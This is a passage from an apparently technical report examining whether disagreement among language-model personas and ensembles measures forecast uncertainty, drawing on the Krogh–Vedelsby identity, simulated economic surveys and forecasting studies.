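An identity from machine learning makes the relation between dispersion and accuracy exact. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for groups of neural networks, but it holds for any set of forecasts. Split each forecast's error into two parts:

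$$p_j-y=(p_j-\bar p)+(\bar p-y).$$

Square both sides and average over the panel. The cross term vanishes because the distances $p_j-\bar p$ add up to zero, which leaves

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(p_j-y)^2=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(p_j-\bar p)^2+(\bar p-y)^2.$$

Rearranging gives the identity:

$$(\bar p-y)^2=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(p_j-y)^2-D^2.$$

The squared error of the panel mean equals the average squared error of the members minus the dispersion, measured as a variance with $J$ in the denominator. This requires no assumption about independence or bias.

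Take three forecasts of a benchmark score: 25, 40 and 55. Their mean is 40 and their variance is $(15^2+0^2+15^2)/3=150$. If the actual score is 50, the members' squared errors are 625, 100 and 25, which average 250. Subtracting 150 leaves 100, and the panel mean is indeed off by 10. Here are the results for three possible scores:

| Actual score | Average squared error of members | Dispersion (variance) | Squared error of panel mean |
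|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| 50 | 250 | 150 | 100 |
| 80 | 1,750 | 150 | 1,600 |

In every row, averaging improves on the typical member by exactly 150. That is why people who build forecasting systems want their forecasters to differ. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five language models on 113 questions from a forecasting tournament. The best team drew on four of the models. Leaving out Grok 4 reduced its accuracy most because Grok 4's forecasts were less like the others', even though it was only the third most accurate model.

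In the table, the error of the panel mean ranges from 0 to 40 points while dispersion stays the same. Dispersion measures how much more accurate the mean is than its members are on average. Calculating the mean's error also requires the members' average error, which nobody knows before the outcome.

Even without knowing the outcome, we can conclude that the members' average squared error is at least as large as their dispersion, because the left-hand side of the identity can't be negative. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that members who disagree widely must therefore be inaccurate on average, though members who agree may be inaccurate too. Wide dispersion in a persona panel is a good reason not to rely on a single persona, but the panel mean may still be exactly right, as in the table's first row.

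The identity also shows why instructing personas to differ doesn't by itself improve the panel's forecast. Suppose three personas all answer 40 and the actual score is 50. The researcher then rewrites one as a pessimist, who answers 25, and another as an optimist, who answers 55. Dispersion rises from 0 to 150, but the members' average squared error also rises by 150, from 100 to 250. The panel mean is still 40, so its error hasn't changed. The differences would help only if they moved the mean closer to the truth.

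### Ensembles of separately trained networks

Machine learning researchers have long used disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, but usually among separately trained networks. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks on different samples of the same curve, and the networks disagreed most roughly where their errors were largest. The networks learned faster when the researchers added training examples at the points of greatest disagreement than when they added examples at random. The networks could be expected to differ where data were scarce, because each filled the gaps between examples differently.

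That source of disagreement shrinks as the networks share more of their training. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained small language models that shared the first part of their training and then continued separately. By their fitted formula, models that separate halfway through training disagree about 63% less than fully independent models, and models that separate with a tenth of training left disagree about 82% less. Personas of one model use identical parameters, so none of their disagreement comes from different ways of learning from the data.

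Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also split a language model's avoidable error into a part that appears as disagreement between models and a part that remains after pooling them, much as in the Krogh–Vedelsby identity. They found that both parts shrink as models grow, but the remaining error shrinks faster, so disagreement makes up a growing share of the avoidable error. The size of that share depends on an estimate of how unpredictable text inherently is. When they rewarded models for disagreeing, the models' individual errors rose and largely cancelled the benefit of the added disagreement, as happened with the pessimist and the optimist above.

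A robotics experiment comes closer to a persona panel because its networks shared a component. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three networks to predict how a block moves when a simulated robot pushes it, using images processed by the same fixed vision model. Under familiar conditions, the networks' disagreement tracked the size of their one-step errors fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.56. When the floor was made slippery, prediction error rose to 2.8 times its previous level, while disagreement fell by about a quarter. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's motion, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. The networks' predictions didn't take into account how the block responded to pushes, so a slippery floor didn't make them diverge. This failure doesn't seem to require a shared component, since *Do Deep Ensembles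 Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that separately trained networks also kept agreeing on unfamiliar data where their errors grew.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, explains mathematically how disagreement can fail to reflect missing knowledge. A machine with two buttons illustrates this. The first button gives the result of a fair coin toss. The second always gives heads or always gives tails, depending on a hidden switch that is equally likely to be in either position. All the available data comes from the first button, so it contains no information about the switch. The best forecast for heads on the second button is therefore 50%, however much data there is. Networks that have learned to make the best forecast will all agree on 50%. Yet their uncertainty comes entirely from missing knowledge, because pressing the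 second button once would remove it.

Young proves that disagreement vanishes in this way whenever training leads every network to the same best forecast. In an experiment with a slightly noisy version of the second button, the missing knowledge stayed at 0.368 nats (a unit of information) throughout training, while the disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats.

Young also analyses the opposite case, in which many solutions fit the data equally well. Each network then keeps part of the random numbers it started from, so the amount of disagreement depends on how large the engineer made those numbers. The disagreement can be far too high or far too low, and it matches the missing knowledge only if the engineer happens to choose the right scale. Whoever writes a persona panel has similar control over disagreement when choosing how cautious or bold to make the roles.

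Disagreement does equal missing knowledge if each member of the ensemble commits to one explanation that the evidence allows, and if each explanation's share of the ensemble matches its plausibility. In the two-button example, half the networks would have to answer "heads" and half "tails". A persona panel could imitate this. Some personas could assume that AI progress has accelerated since the model's training data ended and others that it hasn't. Their forecasts would then differ because of a disagreement about the world. But someone has to think of this possibility and decide how many personas should assume it, so the spread of forecasts depends on that person's own probabilities.

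## How far do personas move a language model's forecasts?

Giving a language model different personas can barely change its forecasts, or can spread them almost as widely as those of real people. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who repeated surveys of economists, executives or the public with simulated respondents to compare the spread of simulated and human answers.

### The ECB survey with 2,368 personas

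*Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat 50 rounds of the ECB's survey, from early 2013 to the second quarter of 2025. Its 2,368 personas describe experts on euro area monetary policy and come from PersonaHub, a public collection of about 370 million short descriptions of people. GPT-4o answered every round once as each expert. The table gives the standard deviation of the forecasts in the median round, in percentage points.

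| Forecast | Personas | Human panel | Personas as share of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current year | 0.030 | 0.164 | 18% |
| Inflation, next year | 0.041 | 0.243 | 17% |
| Inflation, long term | 0.009 | 0.210 | 4% |
| Growth, next year | 0.048 | 0.257 | 19% |
| Unemployment, current year | 0.047 | 0.194 | 24% |
| Unemployment, long term | 0.024 | 0.582 | 4% |

For next year's inflation, the median interquartile range was 0.3 points among the humans and zero among the personas, so in at least half the rounds, at least half of the personas gave exactly the same number. If every answer in a round were one of two numbers 0.1 points apart, a standard deviation of 0.041 would mean that about 79% of the personas chose one number and 21% chose the other.

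Some or all of this small dispersion may be sampling noise, since the temperature was 1. Iadisernia and Camassa also ran the survey 100 times per round without personas. Comparing the dispersion of these runs with that of the persona panel could have shown how much of the 0.041 was noise, but they compared only accuracy. The average difference in error was 0.01 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

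The median persona forecast was about as accurate as the median human forecast. For the next year's inflation, its average error from 2013 to 2023 was 0.95 percentage points, compared with 1.00 for the human median. Memorized outcomes are unlikely to explain most of the agreement among personas. GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, but forecasts based on memorized outcomes would probably have had a much smaller error.

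### How the design could have narrowed the panel

Iadisernia and Camassa used a second model to screen out any persona description that expressed a judgement, with phrases such as "skeptical of" or "optimistic about". One persona that passed is a financial economist who studies how closely the euro area's economic cycle follows that of the US. That description gives no reason to forecast higher or lower inflation than a colleague would. In the terms of the previous section, this screen set every persona's stance close to zero, so even a model that responds strongly to stances would have had little to respond to.

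The personas' prompts also contained the same briefing, made up of the latest economic data, the full text of the ECB's most recent policy statement and the median forecasts from the previous survey round. The January 2013 prompts, for example, gave the last panel's median inflation forecast as 1.8% for both 2013 and 2014. Human panellists can look up the same figures, but they also have their own models and sources.

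A shared starting number can reduce dispersion as herding does, by pulling every forecast towards the same value. The prompt also required numbers without explanation, so the model had no space to reason about what a particular expert might notice in the data.

Iadisernia and Camassa didn't vary the screen or the briefing, so we can't tell from their experiment how much each contributed. They conclude that persona prompts have a limited effect on the model in this kind of task. That is fair for neutral biographies with a shared briefing, but personas with strong opinions might have produced a wider spread of forecasts.

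### Company executives with a track record

Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, found much more dispersion. They used a quarterly survey in which chief financial officers (CFOs) of US companies rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. For each of 6,075 answers given between 2002 and 2025, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answer as the same executive at the same company on the same date. The standard deviation within a quarter averaged 12.3 points for the simulated CFOs and 16.5 for the real ones, and the ratio of the first to the second averaged 0.75.

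These personas contained far more than a job description. Each prompt named the executive and the company and gave details such as the company's industry, revenue, number of employees and share of foreign sales. The model could also search the web for information from before the survey date. If the executive had answered earlier surveys, the prompt listed up to 12 of those answers, along with the model's own earlier forecasts for that person. The prompt included an instruction to treat the past answers as strong evidence of how optimistic the person usually was.

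The past answers seem to account for most of the dispersion. The simulated panel's forecasts were 90% as dispersed as the human ones for executives with a history in the prompt, but only 26% as dispersed for those answering for the first time, even though the prompts described different companies in different industries. The two groups contain different people, which could explain some of the gap, but Graham and colleagues also reran 3,594 of the forecasts with parts of the prompt removed. Forecasts made with the full prompt explained 38% of the variation in the real CFOs' answers, while those made without the history explained about 10%, whether or not the model could search the web.

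The executive in a sample prompt had given answers of 55, 58 and 60 in three earlier quarters, and the model's forecasts for those quarters were 54.3, 56.7 and 59.0. If another executive usually answers around 30, the model will forecast an answer near 30. Most of the disagreement in the simulated panel therefore comes from disagreement among humans that the researchers had already measured and put in the prompts.

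Sampling noise was small by comparison. Graham and colleagues ran each prompt three times and used the mean answer. The standard deviation across the three answers averaged 2.2 points.

The two studies also differ in model and question. GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-4o, and rating one's own optimism leaves more room for personality than forecasting inflation does. But the first-time CFOs are the closest match to the simulated ECB panel, because in both cases the model was given a person's background but not their past answers. The two figures are fairly close, at 26% and 17%. A persona panel on a new question is more like these two cases than like the CFOs with a history, because nobody has past human answers to that question.

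### The US survey of forecasters

In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2025), Hansen, Horton and colleagues built personas from real members of the US panel. They collected each forecaster's education, job title, employer, location and country of origin from public sources, and had GPT-4o mini fill in the survey for every quarter from 1999 to 2023. As in the ECB experiment, each prompt included recent data and the previous survey's median forecasts.

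The personal details had little effect on accuracy. Averaged over all the variables, removing them raised the error by 14% for the current quarter and 6% for four quarters ahead. Most of the individual changes were not statistically significant. The shared evidence mattered much more. When the prompt also left out the recent data and the previous medians, the error for current-quarter real GDP was more than seven times as large as with the full prompt.

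In a summary of the paper, Hansen and colleagues say that the simulated panel replicates the dispersion of the human survey. But Graham and colleagues examined the paper's charts of individual forecasts and found the simulated forecasts visibly more concentrated than the human ones in most of the quarters and variables shown.

The paper's table of standard deviations can't settle this, because it appears to pool forecasts from all 25 years. A pooled standard deviation reflects both disagreement within a quarter and changes from one quarter to the next. If every member of a panel forecast 1% in one quarter and 5% in another, they would never disagree, but the pooled standard deviation would be 2 points. Pooling may explain why the standard deviation of the simulated forecasts of inflation one quarter ahead is 0.57 points larger than that of the human forecasts, since the simulated median moved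 more with the business cycle.

The charts show one case in which simulated dispersion rose when it should have: during the pandemic in 2020, forecasts of real GDP were unusually far apart in both panels. Elsewhere, how closely the two panels' dispersion matched depended on the variable, the horizon and the quarter. Hansen and colleagues saw no clear pattern in whether the match was better or worse in uncertain times.

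### Roles, attitudes and wording

The economic surveys mostly used personas without opinions. Comparing prompts on the same questions can show how much a role shifts a stated probability. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts with four models on 100 yes-or-no questions about events in late 2024. They set the temperature to 0 to reduce sampling noise. One prompt asked the model to answer as a superforecaster, and a control prompt gave no role.

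The average forecast was 45.3% with both the superforecaster prompt and the control prompt. But the superforecaster prompt moved forecasts further from 50%, to an average distance of 17.1 points compared with 13.4 for the control, without making them more accurate. A longer version of the superforecaster prompt didn't improve accuracy either.

An effect of this kind could make dispersion misleading, because forecasts could differ most on the questions where the model is most confident. Suppose the role multiplies every forecast's distance from 50% by 1.28, the ratio of the two averages. Forecasters with and without the role would agree on a question where the model would otherwise answer 50%. If the model would otherwise answer 20%, the role would lower the answer to about 12%, leaving the two forecasters 8 points apart.

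Instructions about how to reason moved the average forecast further than the role did. In a second experiment with the same questions and six models, the average forecast was 38.4% with a prompt to consider how often similar events had happened in the past, and 50.0% with a prompt, written by superforecasters, to work through conditional odds. The questions and evidence were identical, so the 11.6-point gap came from the prompts. Forecasts made with the conditional-odds prompt were also significantly less accurate than those made with the control prompt.

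Controlled evidence on how optimism or caution affects stated probabilities is scarcer, but opinionated roles clearly change the attitudes models express. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) tested three models on questions about the environment. Playing an employee at an environmental organisation raised environmental concern in all three, and playing an economic liberal tended to lower it. Their answers as a start-up employee or a CFO were closer to their answers without a role. A job title that implies no opinion on the subject therefore seems to have less effect than one that does, which fits the narrow ECB panel. Iadisernia and Camassa also cite an experiment by Ali Zarifhonarvar in which personas with political views had partisan biases in their inflation expectations, much as real people do.

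Describing a persona's behaviour may have more effect than describing its character. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites earlier work in which persona effects carried over from one story to another only when the words of the description corresponded to actions. In that work, the story around a task explained several times more of the variation in behaviour than the persona did. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) similarly defines its personas by what an agent intends to do when a choice is risky, and avoids broad trait labels. The cyber personas described at the start of this report include phrases like this, such as "conservative estimates", so the neutral economists may be a poor guide to how far apart the cyber personas' forecasts will be.

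A persona's effect can also depend on how the prompt introduces it. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common formats, including "You are a…", "Think of a…", an interview transcript and just a name such as "Ms. Garcia", and cites evidence that results can vary significantly with the wording. Sensitivity also varies by model. In *Greener Than Humans?*, xAI's Grok 4.1 was the most sensitive of the three models, and OpenAI's GPT 5.2 the least, both to roles and to whether the prompt assigned them in the first or second person.

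### Simulated members of the public

Social scientists noticed the lack of variation when they began using language models to simulate survey respondents. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites several studies, including an early one by Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in which simulated respondents matched overall patterns but varied too little as individuals and as groups. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) found that GPT-3.5 gave the same or nearly the same answer every time to several questions on which people disagree. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), they called this a "correct answer" effect. *Necessary for What?* (2026) lists seven evaluations in which simulated respondents could approximate average opinion while misrepresenting how opinions vary between people.

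Newer models' answers also often vary less across personas than real people's answers do. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes a test of 31 models, each of which answered 20 times as each of 30 real people. On a five-point question about disliking change, the real people's answers had a standard deviation of 0.83. The researchers averaged each persona's 20 answers, which removes most of the sampling noise. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.55 for the average model, and it was below the human figure for 29 of the 31 models.

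Models that played the same 30 people differed widely in how much their answers varied between personas. With OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, the personas' average answers had a standard deviation of only 0.07, although the model's overall average of 1.99 was close to the human average of 2.07. With Google's gemini-3-flash, the standard deviation was 0.95, larger than among the real people.

That larger figure didn't mean the model represented the people more accurately. Each persona included a statement of how relevant change was to the person, and gemini-3-flash's answers followed that statement almost perfectly, with a correlation of −0.94. The model's answers had a correlation of only −0.10 with the real people's answers. A single suggestive line in the persona had produced a realistic amount of dispersion, but with the wrong people at the high and low ends.

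Training seems able to correct the lack of variation in language models' answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variation by the chance that two randomly chosen answers are identical. That chance is 50% if people split evenly between two options, and 82% if a model chooses one of them 90% of the time. After enough additional training on real survey answers, four models came close to the human level on three surveys. But this method needs many human answers, and the variation it produces again copies human disagreement.

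A simpler way to change the dispersion is to adjust the temperature. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a GPT model could match the distribution of answers to a Bank of England household survey quite well "with the help of temperature tuning". If the model gives option $i$ a probability of $q_i$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$q_i(T)=\frac{q_i^{1/T}}{\sum_k q_k^{1/T}}.$$

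Changing a model's sampling temperature changes the spread of its repeated forecasts, even when nothing about the quantity being forecast has changed. Suppose a model asked to forecast inflation answers 2.0% with probability 0.8 and 2.1% with probability 0.2 at a temperature of 1. Its repeated answers then have a standard deviation of 0.040 percentage points. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and the standard deviation falls to 0.024. At a temperature of 2, it rises to 0.047.

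### What the absolute size can tell a reader

The table expresses the dispersion in these studies as a share of the human standard deviation on the same question.

| Panel | Main content of the personas | Share of human dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-mini, dislike of change | Personal details | 8% |
| GPT-4o, next year's inflation | Neutral professional biography | 17% |
| GPT-5.4, first-time CFOs | Company profile | 26% |
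| Average of 31 models, dislike of change | Personal details | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, CFOs with a history | Company profile and past answers | 90% |
| gemini-3-flash, dislike of change | Personal details | 114% |

The dispersion of a persona panel depends too heavily on the panel's design to be read directly as uncertainty. Suppose human experts' estimates of an attack's chance of success would have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A persona panel that reproduced the same share of that dispersion as the first-time CFOs would have a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and one with gemini-3-flash's share would have a standard deviation of 11.4. Because this difference would come from the choice of model and personas, the 2.6 points wouldn't be evidence that the attack's chance of success was fairly certain.

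Multiplying a persona panel's dispersion by a fixed factor wouldn't reliably bring it up to the human level, because the right factor can differ between forecasts within one experiment. In the ECB experiment, human disagreement about unemployment tripled between the current year and the long term, from 0.194 to 0.582 points. The personas' dispersion halved, from 0.047 to 0.024, although the average error of their median rose from 0.2 to 1.0 points. Matching the human panel would mean multiplying the personas' dispersion by about 4 for the current year and 24 for the long term, and nobody could have worked out either factor from the personas' answers alone.

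## Does dispersion among LLM forecasts predict how wrong they are?

Researchers have compared the dispersion of LLM answers with later outcomes in panels where one model family played different roles, in repeated runs of one model, and in panels of models from different companies. In the first two settings, greater dispersion went with larger errors. But the studies that controlled for simpler information, such as a share price's past volatility, found no clear evidence that dispersion helped predict errors beyond what that information already predicted.

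### How accurate the forecasts are now

The best LLM forecasting systems do about as well as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, takes its questions from prediction markets and public data series. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. The institute has to extrapolate from them and acknowledges that the extrapolation gets less reliable with time.

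A tournament in which humans and AI systems answered the same new questions had a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the top ten, finishing 12 points behind the humans.

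This accuracy may not extend to AI risk. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The step probabilities in a cyber risk model are all conditional. Alexander also notes that top AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, just as human ones have. In the summer of 2026, both groups gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

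### Seven investment roles on one model family

Of the studies that compare forecasts with outcomes, Ramdowar's is the closest to a persona panel. His seven simulated advisors forecast the returns of 232 assets, mostly shares, about three months ahead. The forecasting platform's archive labels them with names such as Michael Burry, Niccolo Machiavelli and Sherlock Holmes. Each has a different approach to investments. For example, Burry's role is to look for weak balance sheets and accounting risk, and Machiavelli's is to look at incentives and control. The platform issued the forecasts in four batches between April and July 2026, which gives 928 outcomes.

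Ramdowar sorted each batch by the standard deviation of the seven forecasts and divided it into quarters. He then compared the average error of the panel mean with that of a forecast that the price wouldn't change. All figures are in percentage points.

| Dispersion | Error of panel mean | Error of no-change forecast | Past volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 | 9.89 | 14.31 |
| Second | 13.14 | 13.09 | 16.91 |
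| Third | 16.10 | 15.81 | 21.21 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 | 30.03 |

The panel easily passes the ranking test, since its error doubles from the least dispersed quarter of forecasts to the most dispersed. But the error of the no-change forecast, which doesn't use the panel, also doubles. The roles disagreed most about assets whose prices later moved a lot, and any forecast of near-zero change does badly on those. Relative to the no-change forecast, the panel did 0.52 points better in the most dispersed quarter than in the least dispersed, with a 95% interval from 1.74 points better to 0.69 points worse. So there is no clear evidence that the panel is more skilful when dispersion is low.

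The panel's errors were almost bound to be close to those of a no-change forecast, because the panel's own forecasts were close to zero. Half of them predicted a move of less than 3.2%. If the panel predicts a 3% rise, its error can differ from that of the no-change forecast by at most 3 percentage points. Actual returns varied much more widely, from −52% to +206%.

Past volatility is a better baseline for testing whether dispersion adds information, since it doesn't have this limit. Ramdowar calculated it from the 60 trading days before each forecast. Keeping only the least dispersed quarter of forecasts reduced the average error from 15.15 to 10.31 points, but keeping the least volatile quarter reduced it to 7.97. When he compared assets of similar volatility, the half with more dispersed forecasts had errors 1.02 points smaller on average, with an interval from 3.99 smaller to 1.79 larger.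 Dispersion therefore had no detectable relation to error after accounting for volatility, though the interval doesn't rule out a modest one.

The four forecast periods overlap, so a single market shock could have affected several of them, and the 928 outcomes are much weaker evidence than 928 independent ones would be. Volatility's advantage over dispersion also depends on the first batch. Without that batch, forecasts selected by either measure have almost the same average error. Ramdowar founded the company that develops the platform and has a commercial interest in it, but this is less worrying because the results are unflattering. Over the whole sample, the panel's average error was 15.15 points, slightly larger than the 14.99 points from predicting no change.

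To correct for volatility, Ramdowar divided dispersion by it. The quarter of forecasts with the lowest ratios had an average error of 18.45 points, which is higher than the average error of all the forecasts. Choosing forecasts with low ratios tends to select volatile assets, because high volatility makes the ratio smaller.

In Ramdowar's results on direction, whether agreement predicted accuracy depended on how the panel's forecast was scored. In 436 cases, at least six of the seven roles agreed on whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same. The direction chosen by the majority was right in 53% of these cases and 54% of the others, so agreement made little difference. The direction of the mean forecast was also right in 53% of the high-agreement cases, but in only 44% of the others. The mean can differ in direction from the majority when the panel is split. If four roles forecast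 +1% and three forecast −5%, the mean is −1.6%, although most of the roles expect a rise.

Panels that agreed on direction had larger errors than those that did not, at 16.8 points against 13.7. One likely reason is that roles agree on direction more easily when they all forecast a big move. Agreement can therefore make a panel look more or less trustworthy, depending on whether we measure agreement by the distance between forecasts or by their direction.

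Dispersion among the investment roles may have tracked difficulty only because the roles could see past volatility in their evidence. In each batch, dispersion and past volatility had a rank correlation between 0.56 and 0.69. A panel asked how often attackers with a hypothetical AI would get past a given defence has no comparable record to respond to, so its dispersion may not track difficulty. If it did track difficulty there as well as it does for shares, it could stand in for the volatility figure that AI risk estimates lack.

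### Repeated runs of one model

Dispersion also arises when a model answers the same prompt several times. In the panels described earlier, this was just sampling noise, but it can mean more when the model searches for its own evidence. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several copies of a model research a question independently. Alur, Stadie and colleagues found single runs unstable because a run might miss a key fact, rely too heavily on the wrong historical frequency, or be an outlier by chance. The first two causes concern the evidence, and further research can fix them.

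In the system built by Alur and colleagues, disagreement between runs was much more useful for deciding what to look up than for deciding which runs to trust. One model reads the separate runs, finds the points on which they differ, and searches for facts that would settle them. An earlier version, which asked a model to weigh the runs and give a final number, was less accurate than the plain average because it gave outliers too much weight.

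Some errors are the same in every run. Alur and colleagues found that models hedge towards 50%, so an event with a true probability of 85% might get a forecast of 60%. If every run hedges this way, the forecasts will agree despite the error, and adding more runs won't reveal it.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the spread of repeated answers predicts error, using 1,614 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. The questions resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after the training data of all the models ended. The paper measured error with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. For comparison, the best of the 12 models tested in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World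 Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) scored 0.135 on another set of Metaculus questions.

Dai and colleagues sorted the questions by each of three measures of uncertainty and plotted how the Brier score changed along each list. The first measure was the model's stated confidence in its answer, but lower confidence didn't generally go with larger errors. The second was the variance of repeated answers. Errors grew with variance, but the curve became less informative among the most uncertain questions. Variance could therefore help separate fairly safe forecasts from doubtful ones, but it was worse at identifying which doubtful forecasts had the largest errors.

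The small number of runs may have contributed to this. Dai and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times per question and several open models ten times. If the answers follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of three of them is less than a third of its long-run value about 10% of the time, by chance. With five answers, the usual size of a small persona panel, this happens about 2% of the time.

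The third measure came from a small language model that Dai and colleagues trained on past outcomes and the spread of human forecasts. It takes a question and another model's forecast, and returns a distribution over the event's probability. The variance of this distribution rose steadily with error, much as the variance of the human crowd's forecasts did. This suggests that human disagreement on resolved questions contains information that a model can learn, and that repeated sampling recovers less of it.

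The human comparison, however, mixes two measures of spread. For Metaculus questions, Dai and colleagues used the spread of individual people's forecasts. Polymarket provides only a price, so for its questions the "crowd's variance" is the volatility of that price over time, the same sort of information that did better than dispersion in Ramdowar's study. The crowd was also far more accurate than the models, with a Brier score of 0.061 against 0.146 for Claude Sonnet 4, probably in part because traders and forecasters could follow the news while a question was open.

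### Why yes-or-no questions can flatter dispersion

Plots like these have another possible explanation, which involves no insight into which forecasts are bad. Suppose a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events given a probability $p$ happen a fraction $p$ of the time. With probability $p$ the event happens and the squared error is $(1-p)^2$. Otherwise the squared error is $p^2$. The expected Brier score is therefore

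$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p).$$

The expected Brier score of a calibrated forecast is 0.25 when the forecast is 50% and less than 0.05 when it is 5%. Forecasts near 50% therefore score worse on average, even when they are calibrated.

Dispersion in percentage points also tends to be largest in the middle, because forecasts near 0% or 100% have less room to differ. Suppose that the members of a panel are always equally far apart in log-odds, with a standard deviation of $D_\ell$. A small change in log-odds changes the probability by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so their standard deviation as probabilities is roughly

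$$D\approx D_\ell\,p(1-p).$$

The same factor appears in both formulas. With a log-odds standard deviation of 0.3 on every question, the figures are:

| Mean forecast | Expected Brier score | Dispersion in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 4.8 |
| 5% | 0.048 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.3 |

Dispersion ranks these questions perfectly by expected error, although the panel disagrees by the same amount in log-odds on every question and every forecast is calibrated. Ranking the questions by how close a single forecast is to 50% gives the same order.

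The distribution that Dai and colleagues fit to each question has this property built in. In its simplest form it is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If its mean is $\mu$, its variance is

$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\alpha+\beta+1}.$$

If $\alpha+\beta$ were the same for every question, the variance would depend only on the mean forecast, but it would still rise with the Brier score. Dai and colleagues train the model to vary $\alpha+\beta$, so its variance may well add information beyond the mean. A plot of variance against error can't show how much it adds, and the variance of repeated answers has the same problem. Ramdowar's main results avoid this problem because returns are numerical quantities rather than yes-or-no outcomes.

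There is a further difficulty with using the Brier score here. Someone who relies on a risk estimate mainly wants to know whether the probability itself is wrong. If the true probability is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-q)+(p-q)^2.$$

Only the second term measures the forecaster's error. Suppose two events both get a forecast of 30%. For the first, 30% is the true probability, and the expected Brier score is 0.21. For the second, the true probability is 10%, so the forecast is three times the true probability, but the expected score is better, at 0.13. A measure of dispersion that predicted Brier scores well could therefore rank the correct forecast as less reliable than the incorrect one.

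A fairer test compares questions with similar mean forecasts. For example, one could split the questions with a panel mean of about 25% into a more dispersed half and a less dispersed half. If 25% of the events happen in each half, dispersion hasn't helped identify any miscalibration. If 25% happen in the less dispersed half and 45% in the more dispersed half, the average forecast in the more dispersed half is 20 points too low, and dispersion has helped identify the error. Switching to log-odds without matching the questions isn't enough, because log-odds magnify small differences near 0% and 100% and could produce the opposite bias.

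But this test also misses some errors. Suppose that in the more dispersed half, the true probability is 5% for half of the events and 45% for the rest. Every forecast of 25% is then 20 points off. About 25% of the events still happen, and the expected Brier score is 0.1875, the same as if every event had a true probability of 25%. Yes-or-no outcomes can reveal errors that lean one way within a group of questions, but they can't reveal errors that cancel out within the group unless some other fact distinguishes the questions with forecasts that are too high from those with forecasts that are too low.

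### Models from different companies

Using several base models helps less when they share more of their error. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and calculated the correlation between their errors. It was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Some of the questions had resolved before the models' training data ended, so the models might have known the answers. Removing the 27% of questions that looked most likely to have leaked barely changed the average correlation, from 0.77 to 0.78.

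Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a "single oracle with noise". The correlations don't quite support this, because he defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Imagine two forecasters who choose their probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the facts, with a standard deviation of 25 points. If half the events happen, the outcomes have a standard deviation of 50 points, and the correlation between the two forecasters' errors is

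$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2+0.25^2}=0.8.$$

They share no information or method, but their errors are more correlated than those of the real models were on average. Two forecasters who always gave the exact true probability would have an error correlation of 1. Spiro compares his figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is informative only if the human figures were calculated the same way on the same sort of question.

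His results on bias are better evidence of a shared mistake. On average, GPT-4o overestimated the chance of a yes by 12 points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14. The outcomes alone can't explain this pattern, since calibrated forecasts would be about right on average. All three models share at least 7 points of bias, which the dispersion among their forecasts can't reveal. These models are old, however, and current ones may have a different bias.

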